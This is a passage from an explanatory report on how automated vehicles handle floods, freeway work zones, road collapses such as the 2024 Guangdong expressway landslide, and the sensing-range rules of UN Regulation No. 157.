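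Waymo prepared earlier for the storm that hit San Francisco on November 18. It tracked the storm in advance and reduced its fleet before pausing service around 11 a.m., according to *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (The Machine Record, 2026). By then, flooding had disabled one car at Bayshore Boulevard and Industrial Street, and another was blocking traffic at Oak and Cole Streets. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the car on Oak Street had stopped in front of water spouting from manholes and was blocking one of the few passable lanes.

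The San Antonio car should have stopped. On Oak Street, stopping was only part of a good response, because the car there also needed a way to back out, turn round or follow the traffic that was getting through.

Five days later, Waymo paused all Bay Area service from 4 a.m. on November 23 because forecasts showed heavy storms and the highest tides of the year, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather* reports that in an earlier storm, the company had paused only after a flash flood warning.

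Suspending service when a storm is forecast removes the delay and keeps the cars out of floods, but it also leaves people without rides, sometimes for a storm that turns out to be mild. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina who specialises in automated driving, told Transport Topics that a pause was responsible in the short term but that a robotaxi service must eventually be able to work in bad weather. He expects Waymo to need more data on floods, probably from a lot of supervised driving.

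### Past the signs and between the cones

Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025, according to EVwire. According to Waymo's account in the amended July version of NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway work zones once on April 11, 2026, and five times on April 19. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars detect and respond to closures.

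On May 18, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. It later recalled 3,871 vehicles, saying the software had failed to recognise the work zone, wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Waymo does not say what those hazards were or how many cars each cause affected.

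Road crews use signs because drivers can't see a closure from far enough away. In the US, the first warning sign for a freeway lane closure usually stands about a mile before it. At 65 mph, a car takes 55 seconds to cover that mile and needs only about 75 metres to stop on a dry road, so with that much notice it does not need long-range lidar. The recall report does not include the warning distance for the Phoenix ramps, which was probably shorter. But a car entering a ramp at 35 mph can stop within about 25 metres, and it can avoid the ramp if the software recognizes the sign in time.

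To use a sign that warns of a closure ahead, the software has to detect and interpret it, store the closure as a fact about the road, and change the route even though the lane in front of the car is still open and empty. A planner that looks only 5 to 10 seconds ahead would not yet respond to a closure 55 seconds away.

Cones pose a different problem, because the software must join them into a line that the car may not cross, although nothing physically blocks the way. On a 65 mph road, crews usually place cones about 40 metres apart along a closed lane. A perception system can detect every cone correctly and still classify the gaps between them, each eight times the length of a car, as free space.

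The second cause can arise even when the software recognises the cones. Many planners compare possible paths by adding up penalties. In an invented example, a path gets 100 penalty points for passing too close to a stopped vehicle and 30 for crossing a line of cones, so the car will cross the cones. If the penalty for crossing is 150 points, the planner will select another option, such as braking. But the penalty can't be unlimited, because sometimes a car should cross a line of cones to avoid a crash.

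A self-driving vehicle can also mistake a closed lane for an unusually good escape route. Moving early into an empty lane is a sensible precaution against a speeding driver, as in the crashes described earlier, but next to a work zone the lane is empty because it is closed to traffic, and people may be working further along it.

The failures in Phoenix and San Antonio therefore happened at different stages. In San Antonio, the perception system recognised the danger, but the planner's response was too weak. In Phoenix, by Waymo's account, the cars did not recognise the closure signs, so the planner had nothing to respond to. The Bay Area cases may include both kinds of failure.

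They also show how a fleet can repeat one car's mistake. Seven cars with the same software are likely to misread a row of cones in the same way, whereas a human driver may well read it correctly after the previous driver got it wrong. Waymo has not published how much time passed between the seven entries. If it was more than a few minutes, closing that stretch of freeway to the whole fleet after the first entry could have prevented most of the others.

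### The June fix and the November ban

Waymo began updating its software on June 16, resumed freeway driving on June 25 and had updated all its driverless vehicles by June 29. The new software recognizes freeway work zones better and gives them more priority over other hazards. It also slows the car when it detects that the car may be in a work zone. Waymo separately changed its operations to help identify planned closures and to let remote staff do more to assist a car that has entered one.

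Slowing down for a suspected hazard makes more sense in a work zone than it did in San Antonio. The danger in a work zone is hitting a worker or a parked machine, and a slower car has more time to detect them and needs less room to stop. But the car is still in a closed lane, and the software or a remote assistant has to get it out.

The planned closures in Phoenix are the easiest to put on a map. But a map that shows a ramp closing at 9 p.m. is wrong for half an hour if the crew starts at 8:30, and it doesn't show an emergency closure until somebody reports it. Signs and cones are usually more up to date than the map because the crew puts them out on the spot.

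The fix did not solve the problem. On November 5, three Waymos entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, banned Waymo from the state's freeways on November 11.

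The DMV called Waymo's driverless freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the incidents followed earlier restrictions and corrective measures, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). Waymo said the incidents involved no injuries or collisions, and it also paused freeway rides in its other markets, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). To return to California freeways, Waymo must show the DMV that its cars can safely detect and respond to work zones and emergency vehicles.

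The absence of injuries is weak evidence of safety. Whether a car that enters a closed lane hits someone depends partly on where the crew happens to be working, and the known entries are too few to estimate the risk.

Waymo then issued two more recalls, which cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, one for entering closed freeway lanes and the other for failing to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The freeway recall followed 11 entries into closed lanes, and Waymo's filing contains no final remedy (Hale, 2026, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*). The cars are staying off freeways for now.

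## Landslides and collapsed roads: the Guangdong expressway collapse of 2024

At about 1:57 a.m. on May 1, 2024, part of the Meizhou–Dabu expressway in Guangdong, southern China, slid down a hillside. Twenty-three vehicles fell, killing 52 people and injuring 30, according to Global Times' *Probe and assessment report released on ‘May 1 landslide disaster’* (2025). People were driving these vehicles, and nothing in the official findings suggests that automation played a part. The collapse is a test case for what a self-driving vehicle's sensors would have to detect.

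There seems to be no well-documented case of an automated vehicle meeting a landslide, rockfall or sinkhole, so estimates of how such a vehicle would respond have to come from geometry and from tests on other hazards.

### A month of rain

The road ran along an embankment across a V-shaped gully. A rain gauge about 700 metres away recorded 740.5 millimetres in April, the most since its records began in January 2021, according to Qiu (2025), in *Report reveals causes of deadly Guangdong expressway landslide*. A second gauge, 15.9 kilometres away, recorded 628.2 millimetres, its wettest April since it opened in 1957. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation report released for deadly expressway collapse in south China*, say this total was 3.75 times the April average. Xinhua (2024) reported an average of 228.4 millimetres in the week of the collapse, which would make the total 2.75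 times the average, so the official figure may be wrong.

Water weakens a slope from the inside. The shear strength of soil, which is the sliding force per unit of area that it can resist, is

τ = c + (σ − u) tan φ

where c is the soil's cohesion, σ is the pressure from the weight above, u is the pressure of the water between the grains and φ is the friction angle. Take c = 10 kilopascals, σ = 100 and φ = 30°. With no water pressure, the soil resists 68 kilopascals. If groundwater raises u to 40, it resists only 45.

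In Guangdong, groundwater built up over a long period and softened the base of the embankment. The lower part and the retaining wall then slid suddenly, and the soil above them collapsed. According to Kankanews's summary of the official report, faults in design, construction and maintenance also had some effect on the embankment's resistance. The investigators found that routine inspections had become a formality and that automatic monitoring was seriously lacking.

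Only light rain was falling when the road collapsed. The danger came from weeks of earlier rain, so a vehicle could not have inferred it from the weather that night.

### How people stopped the traffic

The collapse removed 17.9 metres of the eastbound half of the road, an area of 184.3 square metres. The gap seems to have started as a crack. At about 2 a.m., Rao Zhen, who was driving his family home, noticed a dark strip 60 to 70 centimetres wide beside the slow lane and took it for a puddle or fresh asphalt. He steered left, felt two bangs and stopped 300 metres further on with a broken wheel. His account comes from a Chinese magazine report, translated in Pekingnology's *The Migrant Workers Who Never Made It Home*.

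Rao saw the headlights of a following car vanish in his mirror. He ran back to within about 50 metres of the pit, climbed onto the guardrail, waved his phone light and shouted. Drivers braked, then released the brakes, apparently while trying to work out what was ahead, and then could no longer stop in time. At 100 km/h on a wet road, a driver with a 1.5-second reaction time needs about 138 metres to stop. Such a driver would have had to understand Rao's signal almost 90 metres before reaching him to stop before the pit.

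Rao's father-in-law, Huang Jiandu, then knelt in the middle of the road, and the approaching cars stopped. A truck driver, Wang Xiangnan, saw cars coming towards him the wrong way and parked his truck across the road (ABC News, *Chinese driver praised for helping reduce casualties in deadly highway collapse*). Modern Express (2024) interviewed a woman who was about 100 metres from the gap when stopped cars blocked her way.

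According to Eos (2025), most of the victims drove into the gap after the slope had failed. The published summaries of the official report do not give the time when the last car drove in. A driver who approached at around 2:30 told the magazine that cars were already turning back, so the traffic probably stopped within half an hour or so of the collapse. Petley (2024), a landslide scientist, judged that drivers on the unlit road would have had almost no time to react.

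The most effective warnings placed a solid obstacle in the lane. An automated driving system might well not respond to a light waved beside the road, but it should stop for a person or truck in its path. Driver assistance is less dependable at this because a system such as Ford's BlueCruise may not respond to a parked truck at motorway speed.

### What a missing road looks like

Suppose a sensor at height h approaches a gap of length w whose near edge is R metres away. It looks down at the near edge at an angle of about h/R radians and at the far edge at about h/(R + w). Between those two angles, it can detect only the top of the gap's far wall, which therefore fills

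h/R − h/(R + w) = hw / (R(R + w))

radians of its view. The table uses a sensor 2 metres above the road and a 15-metre gap, slightly shorter than the one in Guangdong. The lidar lines are 0.3 degrees apart and the camera has the narrow lens from the TruckDrive tests.

| Distance to the gap | Angle filled by the far wall | Visible part of the wall | Lidar lines that hit it | Height in the camera image |
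|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 0.53° | 60 cm | 1 or 2 | 68 px |
| 100 m | 0.15° | 30 cm | 1, half the time | 19 px |
| 200 m | 0.04° | 15 cm | 1, about one time in eight | 5 px |

A hole large enough to hold several cars is therefore about as hard to detect from 100 metres away as a kerbstone lying across the road. The crack that Rao noticed would have been far harder to detect. If a crack 65 centimetres wide runs across the lane, at least one lidar line is certain to hit its far side only when the car is within about 15 metres. A car travelling at 100 km/h covers that distance in about half a second.

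A lidar cannot reliably detect a distant hole from the absence of returning light, because intact asphalt at that distance also returns very little. At 100 metres, the beam meets the road at an angle of about one degree, and a rough surface at that angle returns only about 2% as much light as a wall of the same material facing the sensor. The lidar in the earlier example can detect a surface that reflects 80% of its light from 450 metres away. If asphalt reflects 15%, the same lidar loses the road surface at about 42 metres, and missing returns beyond that distance are normal.

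A planner could be designed to drive only on road that the sensors have confirmed is there. If they can confirm 42 metres ahead, and the car takes half a second to react and brakes at 4 m/s² in the wet, its highest safe speed is 59 km/h. The car would have to stay below that speed on every wet motorway, although hardly any have a missing section of road.

The far wall of the gap is a better clue than the missing asphalt, because it faces the sensor and returns more light. A line of laser points spanning the lane slightly below the expected road surface would be good evidence of a gap, but not conclusive, because puddle reflections and ordinary dips can also produce points below the road. At 100 km/h on a wet road, the car needs about 110 metres to stop, and at that distance a single scan has only a 42% chance of including at least one such line. The scan repeats every tenth of a second, but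 the car travels almost 3 metres in that time.

A camera has enough pixels in daylight, but at night it depends on the headlights, and the software has to classify a dark strip as a hole, a shadow, a puddle or a repair. Rao misjudged such a strip from close up.

Published detection tests cover obstacles on the road much better than holes in it. The tests of Telescope and NOVA described earlier included debris and unfamiliar objects, but they measured how well software finds or follows objects. A model could therefore do well on them without recognising a missing stretch of road.

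### Before, during and after a slide

A landslide gives different clues as it develops.

| Stage | What vehicle sensors could detect | What a person might notice |
|---|---|---|
| The slope moves by millimetres | Almost nothing in one pass, perhaps a new bump or dip | Fresh cracks, a leaning post, muddy water from the slope |
| Rock or mud is moving | Debris that has entered the field of view | Small stones on the road, dust, moving trees |
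| Debris blocks the road | Rocks and mud, as obstacles | The same, and stopped cars |
| The road is missing | A thin strip of the far wall, and other traffic | Cars stopping, turning round or vanishing |

A slope that moves 15 millimetres a year shifts by 0.04 millimetres a day, far too little for a passing lidar to measure. A fleet that used the same road every day might detect damage to the surface instead. A local resident told the magazine that the Guangdong road had always been bumpy for several kilometres around the site. But bumps are common on mountain roads, and most aren't followed by a collapse.

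Moving debris leaves very little time to react. A rock that drops from 20 metres above the road lands after about 2 seconds, and a car at 100 km/h travels 56 metres in that time. The rock may also start outside the sensors' view. A lidar that covers 15 degrees above the horizon can't detect a rock at that height once the car is within about 67 metres of it.

Debris that has stopped moving is a more ordinary detection problem. At 100 metres, a rock half a metre tall fills 37 pixels of the narrow camera image, and a lidar line will usually hit it.

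Where a road has collapsed, other traffic may be the best evidence of the danger. If the tracker loses a car 80 metres ahead on a straight, clear road, the software could easily treat this as a tracking fault. Slowing down would be sensible whether the cause was a fault, fog or a hole. Several cars driving towards the vehicle on the wrong side of the road are stronger evidence, and a planner that only steered around them and continued would fail to respond to the danger further ahead.

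### Measuring a slope before it fails

Radar satellites can measure slow movement that no passing vehicle would detect. The satellite sends radio waves at the same hillside on each pass and compares their phase, which is the position of the returning wave in its cycle. If the ground moves a distance d towards or away from the satellite, the phase changes by

Δφ = 4πd / λ

At a wavelength λ of 5.5 centimetres, a movement of 1 millimetre changes the phase by 13 degrees. In *Analysis of landslide on Meizhou-Dapu expressway based on satellite remote sensing*, Zheng, Lu and colleagues (2025) applied this method to images from before the collapse. They found that movement had concentrated in the area that later failed, and that the top and foot of the slope had been slowly separating long before the accident. The movement also followed the seasonal rainfall.

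The slope moved measurably before it collapsed, but the researchers knew where to look. Judging the method as a warning system would also require knowing how many other slopes moved the same way and did not collapse. The satellite they used, Sentinel-1A, returns only every 12 days, so it can identify slopes that need attention but would probably miss the last hours before a collapse.

A ground-based slope radar uses the same principle and can repeat the measurement every few minutes. Engineers can estimate the time of failure from how the movement speeds up. In many slopes, the inverse of the speed falls roughly in a straight line and reaches zero when the slope fails. If a slope moves at 10 millimetres a day on Monday and 20 on Wednesday, the inverse has halved in two days and will reach zero on Friday. But if Wednesday's measurement is wrong by 15% either way, the forecast ranges from about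 a day and a half to nearly three days after Wednesday. Some slopes give much less notice. Changes in humidity also shift the phase, which can cause false alarms in the weather when slopes are most likely to fail.

Tilt sensors are cheaper. If the top of a one-metre post moves by a millimetre, the post tilts by about 0.06 degrees, and a sensor on it can report this within minutes. Each sensor measures only one spot, and an animal or a maintenance crew can disturb it. Operators can reduce false alarms by requiring neighbouring sensors to detect movement too, but they may then miss a small slide.

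After the collapse, the Guangdong authorities inspected 11,370 roadside slopes and found 4,252 hazards, all of which they say they have dealt with, according to Qiu (2026) in *Guangdong announces thousands of road hazards addressed following landslide*. If each inspected slope had a monitor that gave one false alarm every ten years, the province would get about three false alarms a day.

### Getting the warning to a vehicle

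Before the road gives way, the danger is almost entirely a problem for the road operator, because no realistic improvement in a vehicle's sensors would let it measure groundwater inside an embankment. In July 2026, a hole about 20 metres deep opened some 15 metres from the shoulder of an expressway in Heilongjiang, in north-east China. The road surface had not sunk, so a passing vehicle had nothing in its lane to brake for. The authorities closed 25 kilometres of the road within two hours, according to China's Ministry of Transport (2026).

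The ministry presents this as one of ten model cases, so the others are also successes, but their response times vary widely. In Guizhou, the operator closed the entrances to a mountain expressway 11 minutes after a red rain alert. In Anhui, staff noticed falling rocks on a video feed at 9:52 a.m., and the diversion was in place at 7:38 p.m. Near Beijing, the authorities cleared traffic from a 63-kilometre stretch before a storm, kept it closed overnight and found no damage in the morning. Closing roads on a forecast means sometimes closing one that the storm leaves undamaged, which seems reasonable for a mountain road at night.

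An alert for heavy rain might not have closed the Guangdong expressway, because the rain that night was light. Guizhou's operator keeps patrolling every two hours for 48 hours after the rain, which partly covers the delay between rain and failure. But if a road collapses at a random moment between patrols, the next patrol arrives an hour later on average.

Newer rules place more emphasis on instruments. Guangdong's draft guidelines would set the level of monitoring according to each slope's risk. Experts who reviewed an early version in August 2025 asked for more on how to issue warnings and respond to them, according to Guangzhou Communications Investment Group's *《干线公路路基边坡养护和监测技术指南（送审稿）》编制说明* (2025). This gap is important because a measurement in a control room doesn't help a driver two kilometres away unless it leads to a warning.

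Operators in the ministry's cases warned drivers through message signs, broadcasts and navigation apps. With driver assistance, the human has to notice the warning and act on it. An automated driving system can receive the closure notice directly, but its planner has to treat the road as impassable. If the car is already on that road, it has to stop, because a new route from the next exit doesn't help if the gap comes before the exit.

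A warning sent after the collapse can still save lives. Suppose a cable along the edge of the embankment breaks when the ground moves, and approaching vehicles receive an alert 30 seconds later. A car at 100 km/h travels about 830 metres in that time and needs another 110 metres to stop on a wet road, so any automated vehicle more than about 950 metres away when the cable breaks could avoid the gap. If the Guangdong cars arrived over many minutes, as the witnesses' accounts suggest, such an alert could have reached most of them.

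Vehicles could send the alert where a road's operator has no instruments. Rao's car hit the crack hard enough to break a wheel, and a connected car could have transmitted the location and force of the impact within a second. A single report might only mean a pothole, so it should only slow the following vehicles. If a second car reported an impact at the same spot, or stopped transmitting there, that would be reason enough to stop traffic.

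## Tying speed to sensing range: UN Regulation No. 157

Without outside warning of a hazard, a vehicle can stop only for what its own sensors detect, so its safe speed depends on their range. For one type of automated driving system, *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) requires manufacturers to declare how far ahead the system can detect a road user and limits the system's speed accordingly.

### Motorways only

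The regulation governs automated lane keeping systems, which steer and control speed on motorways without further input from the driver. Where traffic law allows it, the driver can do something else, such as watch a screen, but must take over when the system signals. If the driver doesn't respond, the system must stop the vehicle. The regulation doesn't cover driver assistance systems such as Tesla's FSD or Ford's BlueCruise.

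The system may operate only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. These rules exclude places like the school street in Santa Monica, where a hidden child could run out, and make head-on crashes unlikely.

The regulation came into force on January 22, 2021, and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record (2020). At first it limited the system to 60 km/h, which made it useful mainly in traffic jams. An amendment listed as adopted in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) raised the limit to 130 km/h from January 2023. To go faster than 60 km/h, a system must be able to change lanes when it stops for an unresponsive driver, for example to reach the hard shoulder.

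### The range table

The regulation defines detection range as the distance at which the system can "reliably recognise a target" and generate a control signal, so a faint laser return that the software can't interpret doesn't count. The manufacturer must also allow for wear over the vehicle's lifetime.

The first two columns below come from the regulation, which assumes braking at 5 m/s². The other two follow from the stopping-distance formula.

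| Highest speed | Minimum forward range | Braking distance at 5 m/s² | Time left for reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 46 m | 28 m | 1.1 s |
| 80 km/h | 60 m | 49 m | 0.5 s |
| 100 km/h | 90 m | 77 m | 0.5 s |
| 120 km/h | 130 m | 111 m | 0.6 s |
| 130 km/h | 150 m | 130 m | 0.5 s |

At 130 km/h, or 36.1 m/s, a system that reacts in half a second needs

d = 36.1 × 0.5 + 36.1² / (2 × 5) ≈ 148 m

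which is almost exactly the required 150 metres. Above 60 km/h, the table therefore leaves about half a second for the computer and none for a human to take over.

On a dry road, a car can brake harder than assumed in the table. At 7 m/s², it stops from 130 km/h in about 111 metres, which leaves a margin of 39 metres with a sensing range of 150 metres. On a wet road, at 4 m/s², it needs 181 metres, so it would have to slow to about 118 km/h to stop within that range.

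The same table applies to trucks but is too lenient for them. At 90 km/h it requires a range of 75 metres, but the loaded truck from the earlier examples, with a one-second reaction and braking at 3.5 m/s², needs 114 metres to stop.

UN Regulation No. 157 separately requires the system to lower its maximum speed to suit its actual sensing range and braking ability, so that it can always stop for a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane. BlueCruise's cruise control, which ignores reported stationary objects at 62 mph or more, would fail this requirement if the regulation applied to it.

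### When the range shrinks

The system also has to detect conditions that reduce its range and compensate by not switching on, handing control back to the driver or slowing down. If fog cuts the range to 50 metres, for example, the table allows 70 km/h.

The manufacturer chooses the method and demonstrates it to the technical service, the organisation that tests vehicles for the approval authority. Before it can sell the vehicle, the manufacturer has to show how it deals with the technical problem in the Tesla investigation, which is that an obscured road can look like an empty one. NHTSA began asking Tesla about this problem after people had crashed. The regulation does not itself provide a technical solution.

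The system must check itself for failures and monitor its detection range continuously. One suggested check is to confirm, after each start, that the system has detected at least one object as far away as the declared range. This would reveal a dirty or misaligned sensor, but not a loss of range in fog an hour later.

The technical service also measures the range on a test track. The distance at which the system detects a road user must be at least the declared value. A system with a declared range of 200 metres would therefore fail if it detected the test target only at 140 metres.

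### Which collisions the system must prevent

The system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". For a car that cuts in ahead at a lower speed, the regulation turns this into a formula. The system must avoid the collision if the time left before impact is more than

v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where v is the difference in speed in metres per second. Multiplied by v, this is the stopping-distance formula again, with a reaction time of 0.35 seconds and braking at 6 m/s². If the other car is 10 m/s (36 km/h) slower, the limit is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of about 12 metres. The duty also applies only if the other car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. If it cuts in closer or more abruptly, the system still has to reduce the risk but doesn't have to avoid the collision.

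Pedestrians can end up on a motorway despite the ban, for example after a breakdown. When the car is travelling at up to 60 km/h, the system must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at no more than 5 km/h. Above 60 km/h, it only has to "implement strategies to reduce the potential for a collision". This is a large concession, since the table is supposed to guarantee enough range to stop at any permitted speed. One likely reason is that a pedestrian can step into the lane when the car is already too close to stop.

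For other situations, the regulation offers two models of a competent and careful human driver as guidance. The first takes 0.4 seconds to evaluate the risk and then 0.75 seconds to start braking. A car at 100 km/h travels 32 metres in that total time. The second anticipates the danger and brakes in proportion to it. A collision counts as preventable if the model driver would have avoided it, although under the regulation automated systems should also avoid some collisions that the model driver would not.

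Waymo's model of an attentive human, described earlier, works similarly, but it starts at whatever speed the car was already doing. This limitation matters less for Regulation No. 157 because the range table separately limits the speed of approach.

### An older rule for human drivers

The idea that drivers must be able to stop within the distance they can see to be clear is much older than automated driving. Britain's Highway Code includes it, and several US states have made it law under the name "assured clear distance ahead".

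In Ohio, a driver who breaks this rule is automatically negligent. The Ohio Supreme Court explained in *Erdman v. Mestrovich* (1951) that the distance changes as the driver moves. It extends to the limit of the driver's vision or to the nearest discernible obstruction in the lane, whichever is closer.

The exceptions follow from what an injured person has to prove. According to the Ohio Supreme Court's *Blair v. Goff-Kirby Co* (1976), the object must have been ahead in the driver's path, reasonably discernible, and either standing still or moving in the same direction, and it must not have appeared suddenly. The rule therefore does not cover an oncoming car or a deer that leaps out of a hedge. In the Ohio Court of Appeals' *Kerns v. Hale* (2024), a pedestrian hit by a driver on a divided highway relied on this rule and lost.

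Human drivers often break the rule. If dipped headlights reveal an obstacle 75 metres away, a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s² can stop in time at speeds up to about 85 km/h. Many people drive considerably faster than that on unlit motorways.

The exception for objects that are not reasonably discernible often protects such drivers, because a court can find that nobody would have spotted an unlit object in time. Regulation No. 157 has no equivalent exception for a blocked lane. If the system can't recognise an obstruction from far enough away, it has to drive more slowly.

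### A truck, a tyre and a pedestrian in dark clothes

This duty is hard to enforce because detection range depends on the object. The table compares three objects 150 metres away, using the narrow camera lens and the lidar line spacing from the TruckDrive tests. The last column assumes a lidar that can detect an 80% reflective surface at 450 metres.

| Object | Height in the camera image | Lidar lines that hit it | Greatest distance at which the lidar gets a signal |
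|---|---|---|---|
| Rear of a truck, 4 m tall, reflecting 80% | 196 px | 5 | 450 m |
| Pedestrian in dark clothes, 1.7 m tall, reflecting 10% | 83 px | 2 | 160 m |
| Tyre lying flat, 20 cm tall, reflecting 5% | 10 px | 1, about one time in four | 110 m |

A manufacturer could truthfully declare a range of 400 metres for the truck, but the same sensor gets no signal from the tyre until the tyre is about 110 metres away, and the software recognises it only at a shorter distance. If the software recognises the tyre at 60 metres, the regulation's table would limit the car to 80 km/h.

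The regulation requires the technical service to check the forward range with a road user, which excludes debris such as a tyre. The car must still stop for a blocked lane, but the regulation sets no separate minimum range for detecting debris. A car could therefore pass the range check at 130 km/h and still be unable to stop for a tyre.

Regulators could require a separate sensing range for each of several standard objects and base the speed limit on the shortest. They would then have to choose the smallest object worth stopping for. If they chose a brick, cars would have to drive very slowly, and at long range their software would often misclassify shadows or plastic bags as bricks. A car can also steer around a tyre or pass over a small piece of debris, so it doesn't always need room to stop. A tyre shed by a truck would be a sensible test object, because hitting one at motorway speed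 can make a driver lose control.

### How fast automated vehicles drive

In a post about its perception system, Waymo (2021) described a general policy that its software "does not outdrive what it can see". Its example is a blind curve on a narrow country road, where the vehicle should slow down because its sensors can't detect what is around the bend. The company gave its lidar's range as up to 300 metres, about four times the distance a car needs to stop from 65 mph on a dry road.

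The policy sounds like the clear-distance rule, but Waymo doesn't publish a table of speeds and ranges or specify which hazards the policy covers. For example, it doesn't say whether the policy accounts for a child hidden beside the lane.

Germany initially approved Mercedes-Benz's motorway system, Drive Pilot, for speeds up to 60 km/h, and in December 2024 it approved a version for up to 95 km/h. At 95 km/h, the regulation requires a sensing range of about 83 metres, much less than the rated range of modern lidars. Sensor range is therefore probably not the only reason the approved speed was so far below 130 km/h.

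Driverless trucks in the US go faster. Aurora's planning figures imply a speed of about 65 mph (105 km/h). At that speed, a loaded truck needs about 151 metres to stop on a dry road. The truck in Aurora's night-time video recognised the pedestrian at about twice that distance.

For a dark object that the lidar can detect only from 160 metres, the margin is 9 metres. On a wet road, if the truck brakes at 2.5 m/s², it needs 200 metres to stop, and would have to slow to about 93 km/h to stop within 160 metres. Aurora's published ranges don't show whether its trucks slow down in such conditions.

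### The next UN regulation

A broader UN regulation, No. 185, will cover automated driving systems, including those that drive in cities and have no driver. The UN's vehicle standards forum approved it on June 24, 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated July 30, gives member countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027.

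The forum's session reports, in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), describe new rules that rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring on the road than on strict pass/fail tests. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

The forum prepared a parallel global technical regulation for countries that don't approve vehicles before sale, such as the United States. According to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the draft requires a system to detect and respond to relevant objects and not to cause a collision, but sets no quantitative performance requirements. The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles are similar. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires vehicles to drive at safe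 speeds, slow down in rain or snow, and anticipate pedestrians hidden from view, but its original performance requirements contain no range table.

This flexibility makes sense because a table based on stopping for an object straight ahead suits a motorway, but would be of little use on a street where the main danger comes from the side. The disadvantage is that outsiders may never get to read a safety case, whereas they can check a car against a table. The manufacturer also gets to argue which objects its declared range should cover.

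### What US rules require

No US federal rule sets a minimum detection range for automated vehicles or ties their speed to it. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and NHTSA uses crash reports, investigations and recalls only once the vehicles are on the road. A federal rule for commercial trucks calls for lower speeds when fog, snow or similar conditions reduce visibility or grip, but gives no figures.

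NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (January 2026) invited public comment on the draft global regulation. Each country decides through its own process whether to adopt such a text, and Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly won't. One obstacle is that federal law requires safety standards to be specific and objective. A range table like the one in Regulation No. 157 would fit that requirement better than a safety case would.

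In its response to NHTSA, Consumer Reports (2026) called for objective criteria and independent checks of manufacturers' safety claims. In its survey of 2,130 American adults, 59% strongly supported and another 20% somewhat supported a "vision test" to ensure that automated vehicles detect and respond to people, vehicles and objects as well as a human driver would. Consumer Reports didn't ask respondents whether they would accept slower vehicles in return.

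### The case for and against driving slower

On a dry motorway in clear weather, a car with a sensing range of 150 metres can drive at 130 km/h, so the rule does not slow it down. The disagreement is about rain, fog, darkness, small objects, and trucks, which need more room to stop.

Slowing down reduces both the number of collisions and their severity. A loaded truck that recognises a stalled car from 114 metres away stops just in time at 90 km/h, but at 105 km/h it hits the car at about 57 km/h. The IIHS study of human drivers' crashes gives this some support, but it groups driving too fast for the conditions with other planning errors, so it doesn't show how many crashes a lower speed would have prevented.

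The main safety objection is that a slow vehicle may be hit from behind. A driver at 120 km/h who comes up behind a car doing 90 needs a gap of about 18 metres to react and brake to the same speed, assuming a 1.5-second reaction and braking at 7 m/s². If the car is doing 60, the driver needs 45 metres. In fog with 50 metres of visibility, that leaves only 5 metres, which a slower reaction or a wet road would use up.

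The crash on the 10 Freeway shows that the risk is real, although the Waymo was slow because of the truck in front of it. Most of the driverless vehicles struck from behind in NHTSA's data were standing still, but those figures cover mostly city driving, so they are weak evidence about motorways. There seems to be no good comparison of automated vehicles that slow down in poor visibility with similar ones that don't.

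Slow vehicles also hold up traffic. The EU rules require automated vehicles to avoid disrupting its flow, and the draft global regulation has a similar provision, according to Consumer Reports. A manufacturer could cite either one to argue against a very cautious speed, but neither justifies driving faster than the sensors allow.

Lower speeds also lengthen journeys. A 500-kilometre truck trip takes about 48 minutes longer at 90 km/h than at 105 km/h. For a taxi service, slower trips can also reduce safety if they persuade people to drive themselves. Waymo has a lower rate of injury crashes than human drivers, so a small gain in safety per trip could be outweighed if enough riders switched back to driving.

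These objections apply much more strongly to driving slowly at all times than to slowing down for a fog bank or a wet stretch of road. The rear-end risk also depends on how quickly the vehicle slows. Going from 120 to 80 km/h at a gentle 1 m/s² takes 11 seconds, which gives the driver behind time to notice. But the vehicle travels about 310 metres in that time, so it has to detect the fog from at least that far away or get a warning from a vehicle already in it.
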